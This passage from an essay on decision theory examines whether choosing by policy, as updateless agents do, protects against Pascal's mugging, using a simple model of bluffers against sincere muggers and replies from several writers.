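A reader of Demski's essay doubted that this problem is special to updateless agents, since an ordinary agent might go without apples all her life because she believes that a god rewards people after death for never eating them. Demski agreed that a broad prior gives such gods some influence over agents who update, but he thought the problem was significantly worse for agents who don't. An updating agent would start eating apples if she could prove that there was no such god, whereas Demski's lizards, who reward people for updating, can still influence an updateless agent after she has seen that she is on Earth.

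Another reader suggested that lizards who punish a policy might cancel out lizards who reward it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case but did not think it likely that everything would cancel. If the rewards are as large as 3^^^3, even a tiny imbalance would determine what she does.

### Refusing Pascal's mugger as a policy

So far, choosing by policy has made vast stakes more dangerous, but it seems to help against Pascal's mugger, because people known to pay attract liars. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* compares the mugger to a robber armed with a banana. Robbers carry guns because people hand over their money at gunpoint, and they would carry bananas if that worked too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) similarly recommends building agents that would refuse a certain kind of blackmailer, because refusing is the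 better overall policy.

Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, expressed a similar hope in an online discussion of his paper. He said that an agent who maximises expected value could probably avoid Pascal's mugging if her decision rule dealt with strategic interactions in a richer way. He called this speculation and had no concrete proposal.

A simple model, which is not Wilkinson's, shows what such a rule would have to achieve. Suppose a known payer attracts B bluffers, who take c from her each time, while a known refuser attracts none. There is also a probability ε, whichever policy she has, that she will meet a sincere mugger who kills N people unless she pays. The two policies are worth:

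Pay: −Bc − εc

Refuse: −εN

Refusing keeps her from losing money to bluffers, but it is the better policy only if εN is less than (B + ε)c. Suppose five dollars is worth 1/700 of a life and a policy of paying would attract a trillion bluffers, who would cost her about 1.4 billion lives' worth of money. Even if ε is only 10^−301, refusing is the worse policy once N is above about 10^310, and the mugger threatens 3^^^^3 people, which is far more.

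Refusing might deter sincere muggers too, as it deters blackmailers, but it would have to reduce the probability of a sincere threat to zero, or to something on the order of 1/3^^^^3. A being from outside the Matrix might kill people to make a philosophical point, or because he had promised to, regardless of what he expected the person he threatened to do. Bostrom's mugger makes no threat, so deterrence is no use against him, and a refuser gives up the benefit εN.

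There are also likely to be few bluffers. One reader of the *Reply* observed that hardly anyone who learned that you pay Pascal's muggers would both want to exploit you and be able to reach you for less than five dollars. The reader thought that someone worried only about bluffers would compromise, perhaps by paying until the requests became too large or too frequent. Someone who really valued 3^^^3 lives 3^^^3 times as much as one would keep paying, and would do anything to get more money when hers ran out.

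The *Reply* answers a similar objection by counting more of the effects of its author's policy. Agents in other worlds, including the ancestors of any Matrix Lords, reason as the author does. If those ancestors had spent their industrial age falling for stories like the mugger's, they might never have built the Matrix, and the author would not exist. Paying therefore brings a further loss, K, and refusing is better if εN is less than (B + ε)c + K. This could work if K grew as fast as the number of people threatened, but it is hard to see why K should grow that fast every time the mugger adds another arrow to the number.

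He also answered that he had chosen his decision rule before the mugger spoke. At that point he considered a sincere mugger so improbable that the possibility barely affected his choice. Hearing the claim makes a sincere mugger much more probable, but he keeps to the earlier rule and admits that this is inconsistent. In the model, he chooses his policy using a far smaller ε. He refuses to pay only because this probability is so low, as under the leverage penalty.

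Even a policy that dealt perfectly with muggers would not protect the agent from her own calculations. A commenter in *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that she could mug herself. Balfour's Pascal, who worries about which road to take, has nobody to deter, so he needs some other answer, such as Hiller and Hasan's matching of opposite possibilities or a limit on his utility.

An updateless agent with unbounded utility may pay the mugger even after he admits that he invented his story and proves it. An updating agent who is now certain that he was lying keeps her five dollars. The updateless agent must still consider a world, now ruled out, in which some powerful being would have saved 3^^^^3 people if she were disposed to pay confessed liars. She pays unless an opposite possibility happens to balance this one.
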